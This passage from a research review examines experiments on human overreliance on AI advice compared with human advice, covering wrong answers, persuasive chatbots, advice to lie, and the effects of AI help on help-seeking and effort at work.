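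Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, distinguish "appraisal errors", in which people misjudge how well they or the machine will do, from "action errors", in which they knowingly choose the option with the worse expected result. Someone who follows an AI without knowing that it is wrong half the time makes at most an appraisal error. An action error is more likely in the case of the students who still bet on themselves after learning that the contrast detector had made far fewer errors than they had.

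### Measuring reliance on a conversation

These measures assume that the helper gives one answer, which is either right or wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that language models often don't fit this description. A user may accept a chatbot's argument but reject its recommendation, or keep one paragraph of a draft and rewrite the rest. The chatbot's earlier messages may also have influenced how the user framed the problem, in which case there is no independent first answer to compare with the final one.

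Ibrahim and colleagues propose measuring how much of the model's text ends up in the user's work, how its influence develops over a conversation, and whether users check its sources. None of these measures is enough alone. For example, a user may copy a whole paragraph after reading it carefully and finding nothing to change, or rewrite every sentence and still keep a false claim.

People's reports of how much they rely on an AI are a poor substitute for observing what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported more reliance were more likely to follow the AI's advice, but the correlation was only 0.43, so their reports accounted for about 18% of the variation in their behaviour. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) identifies five patterns of behaviour during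 the interaction that are associated with overreliance.

Simulated users can't yet replace people in this research. In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) tested whether openly available language models could reproduce how often people relied on an AI's answers. The best model was off by 22.5 percentage points.

Personal and moral questions are harder still. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that they may have no single correct answer. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest judging reliance by its results, such as whether users achieved their goals and how they felt days or weeks later. They would call it overreliance if someone relied on a model and did not get the result they wanted. But this approach has the same flaw as outcome-graded reliance, because someone can follow excellent career advice and still be unlucky.

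In a fairer test, researchers would randomly assign people with similar problems to an AI, a human adviser or no adviser, and compare how well each group did on average. They still couldn't tell whether any one person had relied too much.

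## When the advice is wrong, do people follow an AI further than a person?

People often follow wrong advice from AI systems, but they also follow wrong advice from other people. Only an experiment with both kinds of adviser can show whether people are worse at resisting an AI's mistakes. Two large sets of 2026 experiments on wrong advice from language models had no human adviser. In most experiments that had both, people followed the two about equally when the advice was the same or closely matched. They followed a chatbot further than a person when the chatbot wrote its own arguments.

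### Automation bias

Long before chatbots, researchers studied how people respond to wrong advice from machines, under the name *automation bias*. The term means using a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing information oneself. This can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation even though other evidence contradicts it (an error of commission), or to miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it (an error of omission).

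*Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of fingerprint examiners, who use a computer system that searches a database and ranks possible matches by likelihood. Examiners tend to rely too much on this ranking, so they wrongly accept more prints near the top of the list and wrongly reject more true matches further down.

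The order of the list clearly affects the examiners, but a list ordered by a senior colleague might affect them just as much. Automation bias is about how people treat a machine's output compared with their own judgement, so evidence of it doesn't show that they would have resisted the same mistake from another person.

### Real and artificial faces

Pearson and colleagues asked 295 people to decide whether each of 80 faces was real or computer-generated. Each face came with a prediction, supposedly from an AI for some participants and from people for the others. Unknown to participants, the researchers had made up all the predictions, and half were wrong. Participants earned £5 however well they did.

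| | AI guidance | Human guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with correct guidance (out of 40) | 30.5 | 30.2 |
| Agreed with wrong guidance (out of 40) | 17.9 | 16.7 |
| Agreed with guidance in total (out of 80) | 48.4 | 46.9 |
| Faces judged correctly | 66% | 67% |

The differences in total agreement and in accuracy are small enough to be due to chance. The estimate for wrong guidance alone is less precise. Participants agreed with 1.2 more of the AI's wrong predictions than of the humans', but given the standard errors, the true difference could be anywhere from just below zero to nearly three. The experiment could therefore have missed a slight tendency to follow an AI's mistakes further than a person's.

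Participants who agreed with a wrong prediction would sometimes have made the same mistake alone. In an earlier study without guidance, people misjudged roughly 30% of such faces, or about 12 out of 40. On that basis, the wrong guidance added about five errors when it seemed to come from people and about six when it seemed to come from an AI.

The same calculation casts doubt on Pearson and colleagues' conclusion that participants used the guidance strategically. They based this on participants agreeing with the guidance much more often when it was right. But people who ignored it completely would also have agreed with about 28 of the 40 correct predictions and only 12 of the wrong ones, because they are fairly good at judging faces. That is a gap of 16, compared with 13 in the experiment. There is no sign that participants could tell good guidance from bad except by judging the faces themselves.

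Among people who received AI guidance, those with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from artificial ones. There was no such link among people who received human guidance, and how readily people trusted others didn't affect their performance either. Pearson and colleagues suggest that AI guidance may be uniquely able to bias people.

This conclusion is tentative because the researchers report a significant link in only one of the two groups and do not report testing whether the link differed between them. It is also unclear whether people who liked AI did worse because they followed it more. The researchers interpret a second measure as a tendency to answer "real", but by their description of the calculation, it measures how much participants agreed with the guidance. It had no significant link with attitudes to AI.

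### A game of trust

Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck found in *Trust and reliance on AI* (2024) that people followed an AI too far. They had described their design in *Overtrust in Algorithms* (2023). Participants play a game in which one player decides whether to keep some money or hand all of it to a partner. If the player hands it over, the sum triples, and the partner either keeps everything or returns half. Players change partners every round, and in one round the first player receives advice based on the new partner's earlier decisions.

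Suppose the player has £10. If they hand it over, they get back £15 if the partner shares and nothing otherwise, so on average they gain only if the partner is more than two-thirds likely to share. Trusting a partner who has usually kept the money is a bad bet, and advice to do so would go against most people's intuition.

The design has three groups:

- The first group reads that the advice comes from an AI, described as a generative pre-trained transformer, the kind of model behind ChatGPT.
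- The second group reads that the advice comes from an expert.
- The third group plays without advice, which shows what people would do on their own with the same information.

The group without advice lets the researchers identify recommendations that most players would find counterintuitive. But only comparing the AI with the expert can show whether the AI label makes a difference.

According to *Trust and reliance on AI*, merely knowing that advice came from an AI caused people to overrely on it, following it even when it contradicted the contextual information and their own assessment. This often left them worse off and had undesired effects on third parties. For example, if a player keeps the money because of bad advice, a partner who would have shared it also loses.

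This is the most direct evidence that the AI label can make people follow bad advice. But the effect may depend on the details of the game. The thesis *Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers*, discussed earlier, used a simplified version of the same game and found no significant difference between advice from ChatGPT and from another participant.

The game also has no answer certain to be right, because nobody knows what a partner will do next. The researchers treat following advice against one's own judgement as a sign of overtrust. They argue that players, who received advice only once, had no reason to think it better than their own decisions. But a player who believes an AI is good at finding patterns in past behaviour might think it sensible to defer to it.

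### Advice to lie

Advice can also be morally wrong. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) asked people to roll a die in private and report the result, which nobody could check. A report of 1 was worth 50p and a report of 6 was worth £3, though only one participant in ten received the money. Honest reports would have averaged about 3.5.

Most of the 1,817 participants first read a short text encouraging them either to be honest or to lie. Other people had written some of the texts. The rest came from GPT-J, an open-source language model that the researchers had trained further on the human texts. The researchers checked both kinds in the same way for length, coherence and clear advice, so the AI and human texts were much more alike than a chatbot's reply and a person's usually are.

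| Advice | Average report after AI text | Average report after human text |
|---|---|---|
| To lie | 4.59 | 4.58 |
| To be honest | 4.00 | 3.92 |

Participants who read no advice reported 3.98 on average. Advice to lie raised that average by about 0.6, whether an AI or a person wrote it, while advice to be honest had no clear effect from either source.

The figures in the table come from participants who knew only that the advice was equally likely to have come from an AI or a person. When asked to guess the source, they were right half the time. Telling other participants the true source made no significant difference. Those who knew that an AI had encouraged them to lie reported 4.61 on average.

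Following advice to lie is different from failing to notice a mistake. The participants knew what they had rolled and stood to gain by following the advice, so some may have welcomed it as an excuse. The experiment shows that an AI can provide such an excuse as well as a person can, but it doesn't show whether people are equally good at spotting factual errors from both.

### Advisers with a fund to sell

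In the investment experiment by Greubel and colleagues, people followed bad advice from a chatbot further than bad advice from ordinary human advisers. Participants first decided how many units of money to invest in each of six periods, then chose between two funds that tracked the same index. One fund charged 2 units on each purchase and 9% of the final value, and the other charged 6 units and 3%.

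Which fund was better depended only on the amount invested. Before any change in the index, someone investing 40 units keeps (40 − 2) × 0.91 = 34.6 with the first fund and (40 − 6) × 0.97 = 33.0 with the second. Someone investing 100 units keeps 89.2 with the first and 91.2 with the second. The first fund was better for investments of up to 66 units, and the second for larger ones. Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund.

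The researchers instructed a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5 mini to promote one fund, chosen at random. Some investors read that the chatbot belonged to their bank. Another participant represented the bank and could earn a bonus from the investor's choice. In other groups, human advisers earned £2.50 if the investor chose the fund they were promoting. Investors with human advisers or the bank's chatbot knew that someone might profit from their choice, but not which fund would earn the bonus.

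| Adviser | Chose better fund when adviser promoted it | Chose better fund when adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, presented neutrally | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot, presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Professional financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |
| Another participant | 80.1% | 48.8% |

The fairest comparison is between the bank's chatbot and the ordinary participants who acted as advisers, because investors got the same warning about a possible conflict of interest in both cases. When the worse fund was promoted, the share of investors who ended up with the better one was 13.6 percentage points lower with the chatbot than with the human advisers. When the better fund was promoted, that share was 9.9 points higher with the chatbot. Investors therefore followed the chatbot further whether its advice was good or bad.

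The chatbots had less of an advantage over professionals. When the adviser promoted the worse fund, 34.8% of investors chose the better one with either chatbot and 38.4% with a professional. That gap is small enough to be due to chance, but only 200 investors had a professional adviser, so there could still be a real difference. As with trust in earlier experiments, how AI compares with a human depends partly on the human's expertise.

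Bad advice did much of its harm to people who would have chosen well without it. Among those who invested at least 67 units, 87.7% chose the better fund without advice, compared with 70.5% when another participant promoted the worse fund and about 48% when a chatbot did.

### Wrong answers to reasoning questions

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven questions that tempt them to answer quickly and wrongly. In a well-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

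Some participants could consult ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, alongside each question. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. Participants could ignore the chatbot and always entered the final answer themselves.

In the first of the three main experiments, with 359 people, participants who had the chatbot opened it for just over half of the questions. When they opened it, they gave its answer 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. Participants without the chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with it got 71.0% right when it was set to answer correctly and 31.5% when it was set to answer wrongly. Participants with the chatbot were more confident overall (77 out of 100, compared with 65), although about half of its answers were wrong.

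Shaw and Nave call it *cognitive surrender* when people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny and let it replace their own intuition and reasoning. They distinguish it from *cognitive offloading*, in which people hand over part of a task but keep thinking about it, as when they use a calculator. They also consider it broader than automation bias, which refers to particular errors.

Across all the experiments, which had 1,372 participants, people who consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer adopted it 73.2% of the time. Shaw and Nave inferred surrender from the answers people gave, and counted every one of these cases. Some of these participants may have read the explanation carefully and found it convincing, in which case they did reason, though badly.

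The figure of 79.8% also overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give on their own. The fall in accuracy is a better guide. Accuracy fell by 14.3 percentage points across all the questions where the chatbot was set to be wrong. If the chatbot had no influence when people left it closed, accuracy fell by about 27 points on the questions for which they opened it, which is still a large effect.

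### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

An AI's answer can also affect whether people answer a question at all. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always decline to answer.

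Some participants could also consult an AI. The researchers chose a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, that almost always got these questions wrong. In the experiments after the first, they showed participants the model's saved answers so that technical failures couldn't affect the results. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

| Experiment | Participants | Reward for accuracy | Declined to answer, no AI | Declined to answer, with AI |
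|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | 310 | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | 812 | No | 17% | 1% |
| | | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 843 | No | 32% | 2% |
| | | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4, unrequested advice | 853 | No | 35% | 1% |
| | | Yes | 39% | 7% |

People almost stopped saying "I don't know" when they had the AI, whether or not they were paid for accuracy. They also gave fewer correct answers. Without rewards, the share of questions answered correctly fell from 27.5% to 9.2%, so some people must have given up correct answers they could have reached alone. In Experiment 2, which measured confidence, average confidence without rewards rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100.

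This overconfidence cost participants money in the second experiment, where some gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Those without AI answered 33% correctly and 46% wrongly, and lost an average of about 8 cents over six questions. Those with AI answered 17% correctly and about 81% wrongly, and lost about 38 cents. The AI group's average confidence was 73.5 out of 100, so many of them probably expected to gain by answering.

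They weren't necessarily careless, because they couldn't know how poor this model was. Marcoccia and colleagues found that stronger models, including GPT-5.5, often got most of the questions right.

### What a missing human adviser leaves open

Shaw and Nave, and Marcoccia and colleagues, compared people who had an AI with people who had no help, and right AI answers with wrong ones. Neither team gave any participants advice from a person. Their experiments show that people overrely on language models, at least in the sense that wrong answers leave them worse off than no answer, but they don't show that people would overrely less on a human adviser.

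Most people who couldn't remember the turtle's colour would probably answer "green" instead of "I don't know" if a friend told them it was green, and they would probably feel more confident. If so, much of the fall from 44% to 3% may come from having an answer available, whatever its source. The researchers could test this by showing the same saved answers to another group and saying that a person had given them.

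Marcoccia and colleagues note that in earlier research on human advice, people usually moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser's view, whereas their own participants followed the AI much further. But the tasks were very different. People in the earlier research typically had their own estimate to weigh against the advice. Logg and colleagues' participants, for example, could all see the person whose weight they were guessing. Someone who has never seen *Momo* has almost nothing to weigh against what the AI says.

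The same problem affects the comparison with the faces experiment, where people followed wrong guidance much less often. Those participants could see the evidence. If the researchers had hidden the faces, they might have followed an AI as readily as the film participants did.

### Fluency

People may follow an AI further because it writes well. Greubel and colleagues looked for evidence of this in their chat transcripts. Investors sent about as many messages to human advisers as to the chatbot, usually just one. The chatbot and the human advisers gave clear recommendations about equally often. Both argued mainly from the funds' fees, though the chatbot mentioned fees in 90.8% of conversations and the human advisers in 80.5%. Adjusting for the types of argument hardly changed the chatbot's advantage.

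The researchers then had GPT-5 mini rate each conversation's persuasiveness from 1 to 9, without telling it whether the adviser was human. The chatbot's conversations averaged 6.22 and the human advisers' 4.73. Adjusting for these ratings shrank the gap in success between chatbot and human advisers from 12.2 percentage points to 2.2, a gap that could be due to chance. This suggests investors followed the chatbot further mainly because it argued better.

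However, GPT-5 mini had also written the chatbot's side of the conversations, and it may give high ratings to its own way of arguing. And the gap disappeared in only some versions of the analysis. Ratings from human readers who didn't know the source would be more convincing.

Experiments with matched advice also suggest that the AI label was not the main reason for the chatbot's influence on investors. Pearson and colleagues gave everyone the same kind of prediction, and Leib and colleagues used AI texts modelled on human ones. In both, people followed AI and human advice about equally. If the label were the main reason, it should have had more effect in these experiments too.

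But people can accept an AI's wrong answers without a persuasive argument. Marcoccia and colleagues told their model to answer briefly, and a question about the colour of a turtle leaves little room for argument. Persuasive writing probably matters more when people have their own reasons to disagree with the adviser.

### Missing signs of doubt

When people are unsure, they hesitate, stumble or rephrase as they speak, and listeners use these signs to judge how much to believe. Pearson and colleagues suggest that people may mistake the absence of such signs in an AI's output for confidence, and therefore trust the AI more. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that language models also tend not to indicate gaps in their knowledge.

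This explanation is plausible, but the experiments with human advisers barely test it. Pearson and colleagues presented the AI and human predictions on similar cards, so neither source could show hesitation. People followed both about equally, which is what one would expect whether or not the missing signs of doubt matter.

The transcripts from the investment experiment count somewhat against the explanation that investors followed the chatbot further because it sounded more certain. Greubel and colleagues used software that scores texts for confident, high-status language, and the human advisers scored higher on average than the chatbot. But those advisers typed their messages and were paid to persuade, so they had both the chance and a reason to hide their doubts. A friend answering aloud would probably reveal more doubt.

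### The reputation of AI

People may also follow an AI's mistakes because they expect it to know more than they do. In the lie-detection experiment in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, people overestimated the weaker AI systems. Those with a low-quality system did worse than they would have done alone, unless they knew its true accuracy.

Shaw and Nave found that people who trusted AI more opened the chat more often and were more likely to follow its wrong answers. Their trust in AI may explain this, but they may also be more trusting of human advisers or less confident in their own reasoning. Shaw and Nave couldn't rule this out because their study had no human adviser.

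The experiments that changed only the stated source are a better test, but their results conflict. Klingbeil and colleagues found that the AI label alone made people rely on advice too much, while Leib and colleagues found no effect of knowing the source, and Pearson and colleagues found no clear effect. This may be because AI's reputation varies by task. Players trying to predict a stranger's behaviour from past decisions may expect an AI to be good at detecting such patterns. They have less reason to expect it to be good at judging whether it is all right to lie.

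Greubel and colleagues found that investors followed a chatbot about as far when it belonged to a bank with an interest in their choice as when it had no stated owner. The researchers had expected investors to be more sceptical of the bank's chatbot. Investors may have thought of the chatbot as neutral whoever owned it, or they may have paid little attention to the warning about the bank's interest.

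A human-like manner could also add to an AI's authority. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of making AI seem human, says that a name, a friendly voice or a conversational style may lead people to respond to a system as they would to a person and believe it more than its abilities justify. The review notes that Shaw and Nave did not test whether such features caused cognitive surrender. Even if they do, a human-like manner would better explain why people trust a chatbot as much as a person than why they would trust it more.

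### Ease of access

An AI is usually quicker to ask than a person, and asking it doesn't bother anyone. In the second film experiment, participants without rewards consulted the AI on an average of 5.4 of the six questions. Few people would interrupt a colleague that often, especially about a minor detail like a film character's hairstyle.

Convenience mainly affects how often people receive an AI's advice, rather than how readily they believe it. Marcoccia and colleagues found nearly the same fall in "I don't know" answers when the AI's suggestion appeared automatically, so its answer affected people even when they hadn't chosen to consult it. Shaw and Nave found that when people had to open the AI chat themselves, those who rarely or never did so performed about as well as people without one.

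Even if people trust an AI and a person equally, they can make more mistakes with the AI because it is easier to reach and they ask it more often. Suppose someone asks a chatbot 50 questions a week and a colleague 5. Each gives a wrong answer 10% of the time, and the person accepts 70% of the wrong answers from either. They will accept 3.5 wrong answers a week from the chatbot and 0.35 from the colleague. An experiment that gave them one piece of advice from each would find no difference in how readily they accept wrong advice, even though ten times as many of their mistakes come from the chatbot.

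## What do people feel they owe a helper, and who do they hold responsible?

Asking a colleague for help means admitting that you need it, taking up some of their time and perhaps owing them a favour. People weigh these drawbacks against the benefits of the help, a choice that workplace researchers call the help-seeker's dilemma. An AI seems to remove most of these drawbacks, so people might turn to it even when they think a colleague's advice would be just as good.

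### The costs of asking

An AI most completely removes the demand on a helper's time, because nobody has to stop working to answer. Canadian HR Reporter's *Why ask a colleague when you can ask Claude?* describes a survey in which 28% of Australian employees said one reason they used AI was that they didn't want to bother a colleague.

*AI-Induced Social Erosion* (Chow, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Zhai and Qu found employees felt more autonomous and less indebted when they got help from an AI instead of a colleague. These feelings led them to seek more help from AI afterwards.

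But owing favours can be useful, because people who exchange help get to know and trust each other, and someone who owes a colleague a favour has a reason to help that colleague later. When Kelley and Caplan studied the research company Bell Labs in the 1980s, they found that its star performers had built networks of colleagues with whom they exchanged ideas and help, but were no cleverer than the rest. A worker who takes every question to an AI avoids owing favours but may not build such a network.

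The risk of looking incompetent is harder to assess. Colleagues don't see a private question to a chatbot. The University of Amsterdam's *AI changes how rookies seek help and adjust at work* describes a survey of more than 400 people new to their jobs. Those who feared looking incompetent treated AI as a safe alternative to colleagues, while those keen to prove their competence asked colleagues.

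Asking for help doesn't always make a bad impression. The Illinois News Bureau describes research by Liu, Chen and others on two ways of asking. Employees who asked for help so that they could later do the task themselves tended to get better ratings from their supervisors. Those who asked a colleague to solve the problem for them tended to seem less competent.

Using an AI can also harm a person's reputation if colleagues find out. Chow and colleagues cite several studies in which people thought workers who used AI were lazier, less competent or less trustworthy. For example, the software company Atlassian found that employees were less willing to recommend a colleague for a project if the colleague had disclosed using AI, even when the work was equally good. An AI therefore protects people from looking incompetent only if they can keep its help private or their colleagues don't mind.

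### Help that nobody asked for

*Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (Harari and Amir, 2025) compared how threatening people find help from a colleague and from an AI. In the first experiment, 761 full-time workers in the United States imagined preparing a presentation for a client. The helper was either ChatGPT or a colleague called Taylor, who messaged them on Microsoft Teams. Some read that they had asked for help with ideas and the helper had agreed. Others read that the helper had offered without being asked.

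Participants then rated five statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

- the helper makes me question my competence
- the helper is challenging my status
- the helper makes me anxious
- the helper is challenging my ability
- I will probably lose status because I used the helper's ideas

The average of the five measures *self-threat*, the feeling that something has cast doubt on one's worth or ability. Participants also rated how willing they would be to accept the help.

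| Helper | Threat, help requested | Threat, help not requested | Willingness, help requested | Willingness, help not requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague | 1.83 | 2.83 | 6.24 | 5.46 |
| ChatGPT | 2.37 | 2.70 | 5.43 | 4.91 |

Average threat ratings were all well below 4, the midpoint of the scale, so most participants did not feel very threatened by any of this help. But participants who had asked ChatGPT for help felt about half a standard deviation more threatened than those who had asked Taylor. When the help was unrequested, threat ratings hardly differed between the two helpers.

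Help from either the colleague or ChatGPT was more threatening when people hadn't asked for it, but the increase was three times as large for the colleague (1.00 points) as for ChatGPT (0.33). This could be because a colleague who steps in may have noticed that you are struggling, whereas a program may make the same offer to everyone who opens it.

In a second experiment, with 571 workers, the helper was always an AI built into PowerPoint. The threat participants felt averaged 2.47 when they had asked for help, 2.93 when the AI offered it and waited for permission, and 2.84 when the AI had already produced a draft. Asking for permission did not make unrequested help less threatening.

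### Is reciprocity the reason?

Harari and Amir attribute the difference in requested help to reciprocity, the expectation that people will return favours. Someone who asks another person for ideas today may help that person next month, so the two remain equals. Nobody can return a favour to ChatGPT, so the person who asks remains the one who needed help.

Participants found ChatGPT more threatening than Taylor in one case and about equally threatening in the other. This seems to contradict the idea that AI help has no social downsides, because if that were true, participants should have found ChatGPT less threatening.

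However, the five statements are about competence, status and anxiety, not whether participants felt they owed the helper something or had taken up its time. People could feel less indebted to an AI, as Zhai and Qu found, and still feel more threatened by it. Harari and Amir's explanation even requires something like this, since it depends on people being unable to repay the AI.

The researchers did not measure whether participants thought about returning the favour, which weakens their explanation. Participants may instead have felt threatened because they compared their own ability with ChatGPT's, or because they expected others to look down on them for using it. Only the last of the five statements is directly about being seen to use the helper's ideas. If that statement alone produced the whole difference of 0.54 points, its average would have to be 2.7 points higher for ChatGPT than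 for Taylor, which seems unlikely on a seven-point scale. The comparison of abilities is harder to rule out.

Researchers could test the reciprocity explanation by telling some participants that Taylor was leaving the company the next day. If people feel comfortable asking Taylor because they can return the favour, these participants should find Taylor's help about as threatening as ChatGPT's.

Participants were about as willing to accept help they had requested from ChatGPT (5.43) as help they had not requested from a colleague (5.46). Those who felt more threatened by the help were less willing to accept it (correlation of −0.47). But Harari and Amir measured threat and willingness after the same scenario, so they can't tell whether the threat made people reluctant or whether people who disliked the help for other reasons also called it threatening. Participants were also only imagining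 the situation, and a person with a real deadline might accept help even if it felt a little threatening.

### Asking colleagues after using an AI

People who get help from an AI may ask their colleagues for less help. In a 2026 survey described in FM magazine's *Employees increasingly consult AI, not coworkers*, 74% of employees who used AI regularly said they now ask a chatbot questions they would once have asked a colleague.

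Chow and colleagues tested this in an experiment with 248 American knowledge workers, such as analysts and programmers. Each participant read ten short scenarios in which they were preparing part of a presentation due the same day while a colleague worked on another part. They had used an AI for their part in eight of the scenarios and worked without one in the other two. After each scenario, they rated from 1 to 5 whether they would value, seek and use the colleague's feedback. The researchers analysed 2,444 of these evaluations.

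The scenarios covered four tasks. The averages in the first two columns follow from the estimates that Chow and colleagues report.

| Task | Intention to ask, without AI | Intention to ask, with AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking that one's view of a past project is reasonable | 4.05 | 3.89 | −0.17 |
| Brainstorming ideas for new products | 4.00 | 3.59 | −0.41 |
| Improving a draft | 3.91 | 3.65 | −0.26 |
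| Searching for competitors' recent products | 3.68 | 3.56 | −0.12 |

Using AI lowered the intention to ask a colleague by 0.24 points on average. The drop was largest for brainstorming, and the differences for checking one's view and for searching were small enough to be due to chance. Without AI, participants wanted a colleague's input on new ideas almost as much as reassurance, but with AI they wanted it hardly more than help with a search. Every average stayed above the middle of the scale, so participants still leaned towards asking.

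The experiment measured only what people said they would do. Participants who rated a colleague's feedback highly in a scenario may not ask for it at work, and those who said they didn't need it may change their minds if their manager rejects the AI's ideas. Chow and colleagues also recruited only people who used AI at work at least a few times a week and did not distrust it. People who rarely use AI might react differently.

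A simpler explanation for the drop is that participants had already had some help, whereas in the scenarios without AI they had worked alone. Someone who had just discussed new products with one colleague might also be less eager to consult a second one. To show that AI in particular discourages people from asking, the researchers would need scenarios in which the first helper was a person.

Participants' comments support this explanation. Several wrote that they would need a colleague less because the AI had already given them enough. Yu and colleagues similarly found, in a survey of service employees in China, that those who worked more with AI sought less help, apparently because they felt better able to cope. Chow and colleagues also cite *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, for the idea that AI lets workers do more on their own.

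Reduced need can't fully explain the drop, however, because the intention to ask also depended on whether colleagues could see the conversation with the AI. The intention was 0.31 points higher when the conversation took place in a shared workspace than when it was private, though the AI gave the same help. By these estimates, private use of AI lowered the intention to ask by about 0.4 points compared with working without AI, and shared use by only about 0.1.

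Participants gave several reasons for this. In a shared workspace, they wouldn't have to explain the problem from the beginning or reveal that they had been using AI. One wrote that the record would show "I've proved to have tried already." These social burdens of asking for help seem to matter even to people who have an AI available. But the workspace may shift the work to the helper, who has to read a long conversation to find out what the problem is.

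It made no clear difference whether the AI had done the task or only assisted, or whether it had access to the company's documents. Chow and colleagues also describe the relationships of non-managers as more vulnerable, because non-managers scored about 0.5 points lower than managers on the intention to ask. But this comparison includes just 21 managers and covers only the scenarios with AI, so it doesn't show that AI changed non-managers' intentions more. They may have been less inclined to ask anyway.

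### Effort beside a robot

People who work on a task together may also feel that they owe their partner a fair share of the work. Psychologists use the term *social loafing* for putting less effort into a task with others than alone. Cymek and Manzey found an example in 2022. They had two people check the quality of chemical products, one after the other. Second checkers who saw that the first rarely made mistakes checked less and less often, and missed more defects than people who checked alone.

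Cymek and colleagues (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, looked for the same effect with a robot as the first checker. They asked 42 students to find defects in 320 pictures of circuit boards. The pictures were blurred except for a small square that the students moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record where they looked and for how long. Half the students worked alone. The others received pictures on which a robotic arm had supposedly marked the defects, and had to correct its mistakes.

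The robot made no errors in the first three quarters of the task and then missed five defects. Students who worked alone found an average of 4.2 of these five, compared with 3.3 for those who worked after the robot.

The students with the robot didn't appear to make less effort. Both groups uncovered about 90% of each picture and took about the same time, speeding up from roughly 19 seconds per picture to 11. Both also reported working hard. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students with the robot kept moving the mouse over the pictures but paid less attention to what they saw.

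This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. It comes from five defects and 42 people, and the reported test statistic (Z = −1.83) would give a probability of about 7% in an ordinary two-sided test, just above the usual 5% cutoff. The experiment also had no group with a human partner, so the only comparison is with the separate experiment on chemical products, where people made less effort when their partner was a reliable person.

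It may also be reasonable to check less closely once the robot has marked 72 defects in a row correctly. Students working alone found about 80% of all defects, or roughly 19 of the 24 in the last quarter. The robot marked 19 of those 24, so a student who kept its marks and found 3.3 of the other five would end up with about 22. The robot and student together therefore did better than a student alone, but not as well as they could have if the student had stayed fully alert.

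In a 2020 study by Onnasch and Panayotidis, participants filled gift bags with cotton balls, once alone and once with either a human or a robot partner. They filled about the same number of bags in all three cases. Those working with the robot reported the least effort, but this was only a trend. *Idle Minds*, a series of experiments on social loafing in teams of people and AI, found that the effect of AI varied with the conditions. So far, there is little evidence that people consistently put in less effort with a machine than with a person.

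### Making advertisements with an AI partner

A language model can take over much more of a task than a robot that marks defects. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, randomly paired 2,234 people with either another person or an AI for 40 minutes. The pairs made online advertisements for a think tank's annual report and could exchange messages while editing the same text and choosing or generating images. The AI, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, could do everything a human partner could except submit the finished advertisement. The researchers did not tell participants which kind of partner they had.

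People with an AI partner produced about six advertisements each, 50% more than the roughly four produced by each person with a human partner. Two people working together produced more in total than one person with an AI. Other participants rated the text of the human-AI advertisements 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale, but their images 0.14 points lower. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where they appeared nearly five million times. Advertisements from the two kinds of team performed about equally well.

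The way people worked changed more than the results did:

| | Human partner | AI partner |
|---|---|---|
| Messages each participant sent | about 22 | about 35 |
| Share of messages about the task | about 37% | about 46% |
| Share of social or emotional messages | about 57% | about 46% |
| Changes each participant made to the text | about 1,400 | about 380 |
| Share of the writing done by the partner | 50% | 58% |

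Participants therefore wrote less of the text themselves and used more of their messages to give instructions. But a language model classified almost half of their messages to the AI as social or emotional. Although 94.5% of participants realised it was an AI, they did not treat it purely as a tool.

Friendliness seemed to increase output only when the partner was a person. In human pairs, participants whose share of social and emotional messages was 10 percentage points higher produced about 0.4 more advertisements. With an AI partner, this link almost disappeared. Ju and Aral suggest that friendly messages help people to coordinate, while an AI needs no encouragement. They did not assign people to be friendly, though, so people who get on well with a partner may be more productive for other reasons.

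Ju and Aral also suggest that people hand more work to an AI because they don't have to worry about being unfair to it. Consistent with this, the AI's share of the writing rose by 6.6 percentage points in the minutes after participants praised its work, while praise for a human partner had no such effect. People might feel they were taking advantage of a colleague if they praised the colleague's paragraph and then left them to write the rest.

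But the AI also wrote quickly and well, which is reason enough to give it more to write. And the comparison with the 50% in the table can't show how willing people were to burden a human partner. In a pair of humans, each person writes whatever the other doesn't, so the average is 50% even if one of them writes nearly everything.

It also isn't clear that people with an AI partner made less effort. They edited less but sent more messages, and Ju and Aral did not ask them how hard they had worked. The study also had no group that worked alone, which a test of social loafing requires. Among people with an AI partner, those who left more of the writing to it produced somewhat fewer advertisements, perhaps because they were less engaged.

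### Who answers for a mistake

When two people made an advertisement together, both had to confirm it before it was submitted. When a person worked with an AI, that person alone decided what to submit, and so was responsible for an advertisement the AI had mostly written.

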